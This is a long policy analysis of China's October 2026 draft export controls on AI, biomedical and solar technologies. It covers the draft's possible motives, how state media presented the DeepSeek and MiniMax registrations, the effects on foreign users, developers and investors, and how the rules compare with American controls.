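The plans for open release changed the most. In July, officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the best models. By October, they were proposing to let developers publish those models as soon as they reported the release. The proposal on acquisitions is largely unchanged and is already in force through interim registration.

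Lobbying probably explains part of the change. Companies had warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make Chinese models less competitive abroad. The ministry said it had listened to major companies, and the two lawyers who spoke to Yuyuan Tantian thought the draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

Banning foreigners from downloading China's best open-source models would also have been awkward for Xi Jinping. According to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026), he promised at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that China would help other countries develop AI and promote Chinese open-source models.

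Beijing may have softened its plans less than it seems. The July reports relied on anonymous accounts of ideas under discussion, and officials sometimes raise strict options just to see how companies react. The ideas about theft and start-up funding would not belong in an export catalogue, so their absence doesn't mean officials have dropped them.

### Preventing misuse and keeping control

In its question-and-answer statement, the ministry warned that AI able to generate malicious code on its own could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems. If non-state actors got hold of it, they could threaten other countries too. The ministry also wanted to always keep AI under human control.

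Chinese experts had these worries well before the draft. In September 2025, China's most influential AI standards body published a risk framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as reflecting growing concern about loss of control over AI and the abuse of open-source models. In March 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of papers on how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse AI.

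Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, made the danger more immediate. Two of Reuters' sources said in July that Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos and feared that Washington might use it against China. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) rates a Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, almost as proficient as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

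Several entries in the draft fit these concerns, including those on malicious code, vulnerability discovery and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. The ban on exporting models trained on core data also makes sense as a security measure, because such models could reveal some of that data.

The draft's treatment of open release fits this explanation much less well. A criminal group would struggle to sign a licence with a Chinese developer but could easily download published weights. Yet the draft would give open release an automatic licence, while a bank that wanted a private copy of the same model would have to wait for an ordinary licence. Trivium warned in July that if a Chinese company openly released a model as capable as Mythos, American attackers without access to the best US models could use it against China.

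Export controls also do little to keep AI under human control. They don't affect how developers train, test or supervise their models in China, so an export licence would make no difference to how dangerous an agent would be if it escaped its developer's control in Hangzhou.

### Is any country a target?

The ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country, region or entity. The text of Announcement 48 supports this, as it has no list of hostile countries or banned customers and applies the same registration rules to exports to Singapore and to the United States. The only countries treated differently in the ministry's statement are members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would get extra help with some exports.

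But officials can apply neutral rules selectively. They could grant an ordinary licence for a deployment in Jakarta and refuse one for the same deployment in California. The 2020 revision did not name a country either, yet it immediately complicated a sale to American buyers.

### Keeping a technological lead

According to Tan, China spent four decades learning from other countries and, having reached the frontier in some fields, must now decide how much to share. CSET similarly saw the 2025 battery additions as a sign that China was confident it led the world in those technologies.

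The draft partly supports this view. Under it, a large model can be restricted because it ranks among the world's top ten, and the ministry promised to stop restricting technologies that are no longer advanced. Neither would make much sense if danger were the only concern, because a harmful tool does not become safe when better ones appear.

The ministry did not mention keeping a lead as a reason, but this is weak evidence that it wasn't one. The catalogue's principles allow restrictions that protect national security, the public interest, public morality, health or the environment, or that laws or treaties require. Commercial advantage is not on the list, so an official who wanted to protect it would probably have to call it a security interest.

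A larger problem with this explanation is that China does not have an overall lead in AI models. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones on average. The draft would also let developers give away the weights of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with protecting a lead.

The explanation is more convincing for know-how that companies do not publish. American chip controls have forced Chinese laboratories to work with less hardware and spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the researcher Alvin Wang Graylin describes the resulting shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". The draft restricts methods for combining different kinds of chip in one large cluster, a skill Chinese engineers have had unusually strong reasons to develop. A foreign competitor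 could not learn these methods from a published model's weights.

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press he thought the draft was partly a response to Western governments' own demands for sovereignty over AI and telecommunications (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). This view is hard to test against the draft's text, because a country that wanted sovereignty would restrict many of the same technologies as one that wanted to keep a lead.

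### Bargaining with Washington

The draft came out after Xi had visited the United States in September and the two governments had agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. The former American trade negotiator Wendy Cutler thought that the new controls showed how fragile the trade truce was and that Washington might soon retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026).

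China had used export controls in a trade dispute a year earlier. On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its control lists. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced several measures of its own (Cui, 2025, *Chinese Top Trade Expert*). Both governments then suspended their new measures for a year as part of a truce, which gave Beijing relief from the US rule in exchange for controls it had barely used.

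China and the United States also clashed over distillation in the summer of 2026. American officials accused Moonshot of using leading US models to build Kimi K3 and threatened an investigation and sanctions. The commerce ministry rejected the accusation in a statement that CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026) translates. Graylin thought that export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies had by then replaced tariffs as Beijing's main grievances. New controls of its own would give China something to offer in return for relief.

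The form of the October proposal suits bargaining, because the ministries can narrow or drop an entry after the consultation without repealing anything. But a good bargaining chip also has to hurt the other side, and the AI entries would do little harm to most American users, who could still use Chinese models through APIs hosted in China and download any that developers published. The entries would be a problem for American companies that wanted private copies of restricted models, but there are few of them.

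The solar entries would give China more leverage. The ministry said that this technology often leaves China with whole production lines, and the controls would also cover key equipment. A foreign factory that depended on Chinese machines and engineers would be in a much weaker position than someone using DeepSeek's API.

The drafting schedule also suggests that the controls were not simply retaliation. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began drafting them in the first half of 2026, before the dispute over Kimi K3 and months before Xi's visit. They may have chosen the publication date with Washington in mind, but they already wanted some kind of controls before the dispute.

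### Stopping companies from moving abroad

Keeping AI companies under Chinese control is the motive with the best support in the text. Announcement 48 requires registration when the owner or controller of a listed technology changes to a foreign party. Such a change takes a company out of Chinese hands, even if it gives criminals no new tools and moves no files. The Financial Times reported in July that officials wanted closer oversight of foreign acquisitions, particularly in agentic AI, and the draft then proposed restrictions on agents.

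Suppose that after the revised catalogue takes effect, a Beijing company wants to repeat what Manus did in 2025. Its agent meets the draft's performance level for planning, and the company wants to transfer the software to a new parent company in Singapore before looking for an American buyer. The transfer would move restricted technology out of China, so the company would probably need an ordinary licence for it. Officials would therefore learn about the plan before a buyer appeared. This would be true even if the agent ran on another company's model, because the agent entry applies to planning and tool use.

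The catalogue would also make the law clearer by listing technologies with stated performance levels, which would make violations easier to prove. By July 2026, Chinese authorities were investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to Reuters' sources.

The NDRC blocked the Manus deal without any of the new entries, so they were not strictly necessary. They also wouldn't stop every departure. A founder who left with no software and started again in Singapore would not obviously be exporting anything, although the travel limits might prevent the trip. The controls might even encourage founders to set up abroad earlier, before they have built anything that needs a licence.

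### How American controls on AI models compare

The ministry argued that all major economies control exports of AI, biomedical and solar technology to some degree, but it did not name any country or rule. The United States is the clearest example for AI models.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to FDD, the ban also applied to foreigners working at Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. FDD wrote in early July that the department had cancelled all the restrictions after about three weeks. Reuters reported around the same time that Mythos was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations.

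An earlier American rule was closer in design to China's draft. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, controlled exports of closed model weights above a compute threshold. Those weights could not go to countries in the most restricted group, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Elsewhere, only companies based in a small group of trusted countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold that Nanfengchuang reported for China's draft. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

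| | US controls on Anthropic's models | US AI Diffusion Rule | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Two named models | Closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Listed technologies, with tests such as size, ranking and training data |
| Foreigners using a model online | Barred | Not covered by the controls on weights | Outside the rules |
| Open weights | Not relevant, as both models are closed | Exempt | Automatic licence for release; exempt once public |
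| Differences between countries | All foreign nationals barred | Groups of countries with different rules | Extra help for some members of one organisation |
| Status in early December 2026 | Lifted | Abandoned | Draft, with interim registration in force |

The American precedent supports the ministry's claim that controls on advanced models are not unusual. The June controls were much harsher for users than anything in the Chinese draft, because they stopped people from using the models online. But Washington imposed them on two models it considered dangerous, while much of China's draft would apply to a technology because it is large, advanced or highly ranked, even if nobody had found it dangerous.

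## How did state media present the registrations, and does the account hold up?

State media presented the registrations as proof that China was not blocking AI exports. The October 22 post describes most of the rules correctly, and Chinese developers kept publishing large models in the following weeks. But the post left out the main business activity the draft would restrict, which is installing an unpublished model on a customer's servers abroad. The two quick filings are also weak evidence about future licensing, because the interim procedure has no step at which officials can refuse.

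### The reaction from 16 to 22 October

People had expected Beijing to restrict open models long before the draft. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the speculation to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. In August, he also noted that open releases had continued. Yuyuan Tantian had already sided with open models in a July piece titled *模型开源，力破西方偏见* (roughly, "Open models break down Western bias").

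After the ministries published Announcement 48, foreign reports stressed government control. The first Reuters report, which AsiaOne ran under a headline about a "tighter grip", described the proposal as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw the proposal as a sign that the trade truce was fragile. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, warned in *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) that Chinese AI companies expanding abroad could face more clearly defined restrictions.

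Chinese commentators defended the draft as normal. Cui Fan, the trade professor Xinhua interviewed during the 2020 TikTok dispute, told Global Times that the United States, the EU, Japan and others also manage technology exports. He thought regular catalogue updates would help stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, from 19 October, repeated the ministry's position that the revision was routine and had no particular target.

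Rong Zhihui, writing in Nanfengchuang on 21 October, agreed with parts of both views. Rong thought Chinese AI governance had entered a stage that put "technological sovereignty" first, but that fears of China shutting itself off would not come true.

This reaction was milder than the rumour Yuyuan Tantian was answering. The account attributed the rumour to markets and foreign policy researchers but named nobody who believed it. Reuters had reported on the first day that the controls would not cover API access.

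Some of the alarming language came from China itself. Nanfengchuang used the phrase "AI ban" in its headline a day before Yuyuan Tantian did. The researcher Zhao Qiuyan told Global Times that the draft would prohibit "core large models", which also made the draft sound like a ban on exporting China's best models.

Investors do seem to have been worried about MiniMax's foreign business, since its shares rose more than 16 percent on the first trading day after the post. But a one-day rise can have other causes.

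### The post's argument

Yuyuan Tantian mentioned the two registrations early and then spent most of the article on the rules. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The catalogue draws a boundary around certain technologies and is not simply a restriction on AI exports.
2. The commerce ministry explained what it would not control at greater length, and more specifically, than what it would.
3. Companies can carry on with their commercial work, and the vast majority of AI technologies will remain free to export.
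4. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone ahead, so the new rules do not stop leading companies.

The post then contrasts China with the United States and describes managing technology trade as a national capability that China still has to build. According to the post, Beijing hopes to use this capability to identify and stop individual transfers that threaten national security. China could also offer its standards as a reference for other countries and gain more influence over international rules.

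This last part is surprisingly frank for an article meant to reassure. The article describes the catalogue as only a small step towards filling gaps in the system, which suggests more controls could follow. Yicai's short version left all this out and kept the point about boundaries.

That point is partly a matter of emphasis. Companies can use a boundary to see which exports need no licence, but the October proposal consists only of additions, so some exports that needed no licence before would need one afterwards.

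### Did the ministry explain more of what it would leave alone?

It did, at least in its answers to reporters. For AI, Xinhua's report of those answers gives two examples of listed technologies, malicious code generation and vulnerability discovery, and one controlled activity, local deployment abroad. It gives twelve examples of exports that the ministry would leave alone or make easier:

| Treatment | Examples | Number |
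|---|---|---|
| Outside the controls | APIs, apps and web pages, software subscriptions, lightweight versions on devices, technology already public | 5 |
| Automatic licence or similar | Open release, own computing centres, chip manufacture, joint research, international standards, own cloud | 6 |
| Extra help, details unclear | Certain exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization | 1 |

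Only five of the twelve are outside the export controls. An open release of restricted technology is still a controlled export, even if the licence is issued the same day.

The length of the answers is also a poor measure of how restrictive the draft is. Reporters asked which kinds of overseas business would count as exports, so the ministry explained the exceptions. The restrictions are in the annex, which has 23 AI entries with detailed technical conditions.

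Yuyuan Tantian's post added to the imbalance by listing the excluded services in full without mentioning that local deployment of a restricted model abroad would be a controlled export. The ministry had stated this clearly in the same answer that excluded APIs and apps, and Reuters told foreign readers about it in its first report.

The omission affects the claim that companies can do business as usual, because installing a model on a foreign bank's servers is routine commercial work but would need an ordinary licence if the model were restricted and unpublished. Liu Hongmei, one of the two lawyers in the post, was more careful. She told the account that companies could apply for a licence and "try to obtain" one (争取获得许可), which allows for a refusal.

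### How reassuring is "most AI"?

The commerce ministry did promise that the vast majority of AI technologies would remain free to export once the measures formally took effect. It gave no total, so the percentage can't be calculated, but the claim is believable because AI includes a huge number of techniques and ordinary models, and the draft covers 23 fairly specific technologies.

But a count of technologies gives a speech-recognition tool for a warehouse the same weight as the best language model in China. Suppose foreign customers use 400 Chinese models, and the draft restricts eight of them. Then 98 percent of the models are free to export, but if those eight receive 70 percent of requests, most use still depends on restricted models. These numbers are invented, but popular models tend to attract a very large share of use.

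The ranking test makes this problem unavoidable. It covers at most ten models on any one leaderboard, including American ones, so the list stays short however many models Chinese companies build. But it always covers any Chinese model in the top ten, so the ministry's promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced is little help to a customer who wants the newest model.

For many foreign users, how they get the model matters more than the claim about "most AI". Customers of an API hosted in China and people who download published weights have little reason for concern. A bank that wants a private copy of a closed, restricted model has more, even though hundreds of weaker models need no licence.

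### What two quick registrations can show

The registrations show that the online system worked and that two large companies could use it within a week. They also suggest that the ministry accepted filings for open release, even though its form seems better suited to a sale with a named buyer. This is useful to a developer that feared the October announcement would freeze its plans.

The two cases show much less about how often companies face delays. Even if the ministry were delaying half of all filings, there would be a 25 percent chance (0.5²) that two filings chosen at random both went through smoothly. Yuyuan Tantian did not choose at random. If ten companies had filed, each with an even chance of avoiding delays, there would be about a 99 percent chance that at least two did, and the account could write about those two. Neither the account nor the ministry has published how many companies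 filed or how many were still waiting.

The two activities that the post mentions together also differ. The automatic licence planned for open releases may work much like registration, so a quick filing in October is some evidence that this licence will be easy to get. The filing is almost no evidence about the ordinary licence a company would probably need to license an unpublished restricted model abroad.

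Later releases are better evidence that Chinese companies could still release open models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Hu Dingkun reports in *开源AI的竞争不是“零和博弈”* (2026), a commentary for the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily. Tencent released its Hunyuan 4 model the same day, and Hu places it in the top group of open models.

If K3.1 Pro is as large as Kimi K3, it is well above the draft's parameter threshold, and Moonshot would have had to register the release. The interim rule evidently did not stop the release. But Hu does not mention a registration, and the ministry still had no licensing procedure under which it could refuse one. The first large open release after the final catalogue takes effect will be a better test.

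### The contrast with the United States

Yuyuan Tantian criticised Washington for treating countries differently and dividing them into camps. Its examples were the AI Diffusion Rule and an "alliance strategy" from the head of the American developer Anthropic, under which democracies would work together to control the AI supply chain. The Diffusion Rule did treat countries differently, but Washington had abandoned it more than a year earlier. The alliance strategy was an executive's proposal, not government policy.

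The account also wrote that China manages the act of exporting and not the technology itself. This is half right. The act matters, since API access from China needs no licence, but so does the technology, because transferring weights would need a licence only if the model met at least one of the draft's conditions.

China's draft treats countries more equally, except that it offers extra help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The post mentions this help shortly before criticising American camps, but doesn't discuss whether the two are similar.

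### How the emphasis changed

On 16 October, state outlets gave security at least as much attention as openness. Xinhua listed keeping the technology safe and controllable as the ministry's first reason for the AI entries, and encouraging open source as the second. Global Times called the revision a "necessary step" in its headline and wrote about preventing the outflow of core technologies. Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian led with the companies that had gone ahead.

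Shangyou News republished the new post within minutes, and the website of Shaanxi Daily, a provincial newspaper, ran it the next afternoon. Neither reprint added evidence. The Hong Kong Economic Journal credited the account for the news about the companies but repeated the account's conclusion about boundaries without attribution.

Coverage abroad mainly changed "registration" to "approval". The Thai outlet Post Today (2026) reported that Beijing had given a green light. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) used the softer "cleared" and quoted the sentence about registration directly below the headline. In China, National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026) kept "registration" in its headline.

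| Outlet | Date | Main description of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Economic Journal | 22 October | Registration |
| Yicai | 22 October | Registration, in the text only |
| AsiaOne (Reuters) | 23 October | "Approval" |
| The News International | 23 October | "Clears" and "milestone approvals" |
| Post Today | 24 October | "Green light" and approval |
| *China won’t stop its AI from going global* | 24 October | Registration, then "approval" |
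| Stan | 25 October | "Cleared", then registration |
| National Business Daily | 26 October | Registration |

Several outlets reported an approval, but they did not all confirm it independently. The News International repeated Reuters' sentence about overseas users almost word for word, and Post Today's opening is also very close to the Reuters text. Reuters' choice of verb probably explains most of the headlines that made the stronger claim of an approval.

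"Approval" also worked against Yuyuan Tantian's message. The account wanted to show companies carrying on as usual after some paperwork, while a "green light" implies that they had been waiting for the state's permission. A foreign customer might even conclude that officials had tested the models, which nobody had reported. A Chinese outlet, National Business Daily, also suggested official permission when its comment on the news described general open models as getting orderly clearance (有序放行).

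By mid-November, state media were using the registrations to attack foreign coverage. On the 16th, the day after the consultation closed, the state website China.com.cn carried a Global Times commentary by a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *“出口壁垒”的帽子扣不到中国头上* (2026; roughly, "The 'export barrier' label does not fit China"). The commentary accused some foreign media of deliberately misreading the policy or acting out of anxiety about China's rise. It cited DeepSeek and MiniMax as proof that China was not closing its door, but added no details about the registrations and named none of the foreign outlets.

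### The appeal from overseas users

The second post's claim that overseas users wanted other Chinese models to follow would be literally true whether it was based on a few social media comments or on a letter from a hundred large customers, though the letter would be much more important.

The claim became broader as Chinese outlets repeated it. The STAR Market Daily cited an unnamed securities analyst who thought many foreign customers had been cautious about the compliance risks of Chinese models. Two days later, National Business Daily wrote that the draft itself had made many customers hold back their money. It named none of them, and only six days had passed between the draft and the first post.

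Some overseas users may well have made such an appeal. Developers like free weights, and a company choosing a model for several years wants to know that updates will keep coming. But if users were urging other developers to follow, they may have thought those developers' releases were on hold, which doesn't fit well with the first post's claim that business was continuing as usual.

### Was the post guidance or reassurance?

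The post was arguably accurate and useful guidance. The commerce ministry's statement supports most of what the account wrote about the rules, and MiniMax confirmed its registration within a day. The account explained the difference between exporting a technology and selling a service, which is probably what people most often misunderstand about the draft. It also listed the compute, parameter and ranking thresholds in one place for readers who wouldn't read the annex.

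The post also disclosed some restrictions. It warned that models trained on sensitive data would face controls whatever their size, and that an agent could be prohibited because of how it is used. An AI start-up founder told the STAR Market Daily that the two companies' registrations gave the industry a compliance model to follow, and expected more open-model developers to register. The November releases then confirmed the prediction that matters most to people who download Chinese models.

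The argument that the state media account was meant to reassure rests on what it included and left out. It opened with a rumour of tightening restrictions and answered it with two success stories from an unnamed source. It did not mention the control on local deployment, or explain that interim registration has no refusal step while the future licensing system will have one. Its claim about ordinary commercial work was also too broad for companies that install closed models abroad, which are the ones that most need a warning.

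The post was fairly good guidance for developers that have an API in China or usually publish their weights. It was mostly reassurance for developers selling private copies of a restricted model, and following it could lead them to export illegally once the catalogue takes effect. Even developers that wanted to copy DeepSeek and MiniMax would learn little from it about how to complete the form.

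## What changes for foreign users and for other Chinese developers?

Nothing changed for most foreign users when DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, and little would change under the draft. The draft would matter most to foreign businesses and cloud providers that want model weights a Chinese developer has not yet published or never will. No other Chinese developer appears to have announced a registration by early December, but Moonshot AI and Tencent both released large models openly in November. A separate American rule on rented chips may delay new Chinese models more than the export catalogue does.

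### How much do people abroad use Chinese models?

The newest figures come from OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single API. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to the Yicai report *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese, and those six processed 53 percent of all tokens. Models outside the top nine processed another 80 trillion tokens, so the full Chinese share was probably higher.

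| Week in 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models | DeepSeek's most used model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 41 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 65.1 |
| 23–29 November | – | 165.94 | – | 100 |

The October figures come from *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). The last row is less reliable because it comes from an AI-generated market brief, 金融界's *OpenRouter最新数据测算* (2026).

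OpenRouter is a small part of the market. As 刘 points out, its figures leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, private deployments and consumer apps. They are also worldwide totals, so some of the users may be in China. Token counts favour cheap models that run long automated jobs. Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought the Chinese lead on OpenRouter reflected cost efficiency (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

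*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, which the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published on 3 November, instead measures American companies' spending. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed about 400 business decision-makers for it in September, before the draft controls came out. Chinese models received 89 percent of spending on open models, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi had 61 percent, DeepSeek 15, Z.ai's GLM 11 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The leading Western open model, Meta's Llama, had 7.

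That is a large share of a small market. Open models processed 19 percent of American companies' tokens but received only 4 percent of their spending on models, 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports. Price explains the difference, since a million tokens cost about $0.13 on average with an open model and $0.70 with a closed one:

(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4.2 percent

Chinese open models therefore received roughly 3.6 percent of all model spending (0.89 × 4 percent). In the headline of *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), 财联社 reports that nearly 90 percent of the open-source bill goes to Chinese companies. But not all of this money reaches China, since a business that runs Kimi on an American cloud may pay only the cloud provider. 财联社 also notes that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, whose closed models compete with the Chinese ones.

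Download counts would be a better measure of how many companies run models themselves, but they are hard to interpret. One company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while another's software may download the same file every night.

The registrations probably did little to increase foreign use. Chinese models had already led American ones on OpenRouter for 24 weeks by 11 October, and their traffic rose 51 percent in the last of those weeks. In the week of the registrations, DeepSeek's new V4.1-Flash-1017 was already first with 33.6 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. This growth doesn't disprove the Chinese press claim that the draft had made some foreign customers hold back, because OpenRouter's figures would not include customers negotiating a private deployment.

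### People who use an app or an API

Users of DeepSeek's app and businesses with MiniMax API accounts had the same access on 23 October as the day before. The draft would not affect that access if the servers are in China. Customers served from outside China could get new models later, because the developer may need a licence to send the weights there. A business that depends on the newest version therefore has reason to ask its supplier where the servers are.

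Users have had more trouble with capacity and reliability than with export rules. 第一财经 reported that DeepSeek had outages on 15 October, the day before the ministries published Announcement 48, and in early November. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new Kimi subscribers three days after it launched K3 because demand had nearly reached the limit of its servers, according to 动察Beating's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the technology site Huxiu about Chinese companies' search for chips.

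### Companies that download weights

A company that had already downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it on the same terms, even under the final catalogue, because the draft exempts technology that is already public. It might have to wait longer for the next version, because the developer would have to report a restricted model before publishing it, and the ministry could hold up the release.

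This would be most inconvenient for companies that have built a product on a Chinese model. Cursor, an American maker of AI coding tools, did so with help from Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, according to 观察者网. If the next version of the Chinese model came out late, Cursor could keep training the old one. Switching to another developer's model would mean repeating much of the training and testing.

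Few companies are this committed to one model. In Menlo's survey, only 10 percent of AI developers did any post-training (further training of a finished model for their own purposes), up from 6 percent in 2025. Of those who did, 91 percent relied on an outside partner. A company that uses a model as published can usually replace it with less work.

### Foreign cloud providers

Many businesses that use an open model pay a cloud provider to host it rather than run it themselves, and the provider sometimes shares the revenue with the developer. Moonshot was working with several American cloud companies on such arrangements for K3, according to 动察Beating, partly because it lacked the chips to serve all its foreign customers itself.

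The two October registrations did not affect these hosts. The draft also would not require a Chinese licence to host K3, because its weights are public. That reasoning would not apply to a provider that wanted a model before its public release.

Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and API on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). An American cloud provider that wanted to offer the model on launch day would have needed the weights at least 11 days before the public got them. Moonshot would have had to register that transfer under interim registration. It would probably need an ordinary licence under the final catalogue, which could take nine weeks or more.

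Moonshot could avoid the wait by publishing the weights first, but then every other cloud provider could download them too. Early access is one of the few things a developer can sell to a host when the weights will soon be free, and the draft would make it much harder to sell.

A provider that hosts a closed Chinese model has no such alternative, so the developer would need to get a licence for the first copy and possibly for each update.

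### Investors

For MiniMax's investors, the registrations removed one compliance problem but left the company's products and customers unchanged. The draft would not affect its apps and API when the servers are in China, so the risk is in licences and private deployments.

Delays alone would cost a company like this fairly little. If 15 percent of a developer's revenue came from new private deployments, and licensing delayed each one by nine weeks, the developer would lose about 2.6 percent of a year's revenue (0.15 × 9/52). A refusal would cost much more, because the customer might go to an American or European supplier and stay there. The 15 percent is an invented figure, and investors would need the real one to judge the risk.

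OpenRouter's rankings don't help much in judging what the approval changes. MiniMax's October model, M3.1 Flash, reached seventh place in the week to 22 November with 4.29 trillion tokens, up 461 percent from less than 0.8 trillion the week before. High traffic can also bring in relatively little money. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 was the most used model overall, but it received only 5.2 percent of spending on software implementation, the most valuable type of task on the platform. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1 percent.

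For investors in private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the rules on ownership may matter more than the rules on models. A change of control to a foreign owner already needs registration and may later need a licence, so early investors can rely less on a sale to an American company to get their money out. A Hong Kong listing like MiniMax's would avoid the problem as long as control stayed in China.

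### Has anyone else registered?

No AI developer besides DeepSeek and MiniMax appears to have announced a registration by early December. This is weak evidence that nobody else has registered, because the ministry has published no list and private companies have little reason to disclose a filing. Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai are listed in Hong Kong and could have posted a notice as MiniMax did. But MiniMax's notice was voluntary, and a routine filing matters much less to a company the size of Alibaba.

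Some of the Chinese press expected other developers to follow. In the STAR Market Daily report that 财联社 distributed, the unnamed start-up founder who called the first two registrations a model for compliance also thought they would make small and medium-sized customers abroad more willing to use Chinese models. An unnamed analyst at a large securities firm told the paper that the route abroad for general open models had become clearer. Neither reported any further registrations.

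The draft would affect the main developers in different ways:

- Moonshot has the most at stake among open-model developers in the American market. K3 exceeds the draft's parameter threshold, and the company depends on foreign clouds for some of its capacity. Its usual practice of publishing weights would let it use the automatic licence.
- Alibaba also has a model above the threshold, but its own data centres abroad should let it use the quicker procedure to serve foreign customers.
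- Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, so a future GLM could need a licence under the draft's entry on vulnerability discovery, even if it were well below the size threshold. This depends on whether the ministry applies that entry to general models or only to specialised tools.
- Small exporters are less likely to have a model that meets the size or ranking tests. An agent start-up could still meet one of the performance tests, and it would have to work this out without Alibaba's legal department.

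A small company that further trains a published Chinese model and licenses the unpublished result abroad can't rely on the original developer's registration. The company itself would have to check the new version against the list.

### Which models came out after 16 October?

Chinese developers continued to release models at about the pace one would expect in a busy autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What became available |
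|---|---|---|
| About 17 October | DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017, with open weights |
| 20 October | DeepSeek | DeepInfer, its software for running models |
| October | MiniMax | M3.1 Flash, available through OpenRouter |
| 24 October | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API |
| 4 November | Moonshot | Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 4 November | Tencent | Hunyuan 4, with open weights |
| 16 November | Tencent | Hy4 Flash, available through OpenRouter |

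K3.1 Pro is the most useful case for judging the interim rule. Moonshot's launch page on the Kimi website describes it as a "3T-class" model (roughly 3 trillion parameters). Maier writes that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It is therefore well over the draft's parameter threshold, and Moonshot should have registered the new weights before publishing them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published them on Hugging Face.

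Moonshot released the weights 11 days after the API, on the date it had set in advance. Before releasing them, it measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that use a security flaw) and reduced that ability. Those 11 days would have given Moonshot time to register, but there is no report that the export rules caused the gap.

There is also no public case of a Chinese developer citing the October rules as its reason for delaying a model or keeping one closed. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 was closed before the draft existed. But this record covers only about seven weeks, and a company that decided against an open release would have no reason to announce the decision.

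### The American rule on rented chips

On 19 November, the US Commerce Department brought in a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The US had already banned the sale of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. Many trained their models in South-East Asia and brought the weights home. According to 动察Beating, the American think tank IFP estimated that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would have remote access to computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips. About three quarters of it was in South-East Asia.

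The new rule applies to any data centre in the world that provides more computing power than about 750 H100s to companies headquartered in China, including their foreign subsidiaries. Anyone who ships advanced chips to such a data centre needs an American licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to apply, until about 17 February 2027.

For training a large model, 750 H100s is very little. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Training a model that needs 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rough estimate for Kimi K3, would then take:

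(2.2 × 10²⁵) / (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 7.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years and four months

Moonshot is especially exposed to this rule. It had agreed to rent newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia for about $150 million, reportedly to train its next large model, K4, but has reportedly given up the lease. DeepSeek should lose less because it does its main training in China and has worked with Huawei to adapt to Chinese chips. However, training problems on Huawei's chips repeatedly delayed its planned R2 model in 2025.

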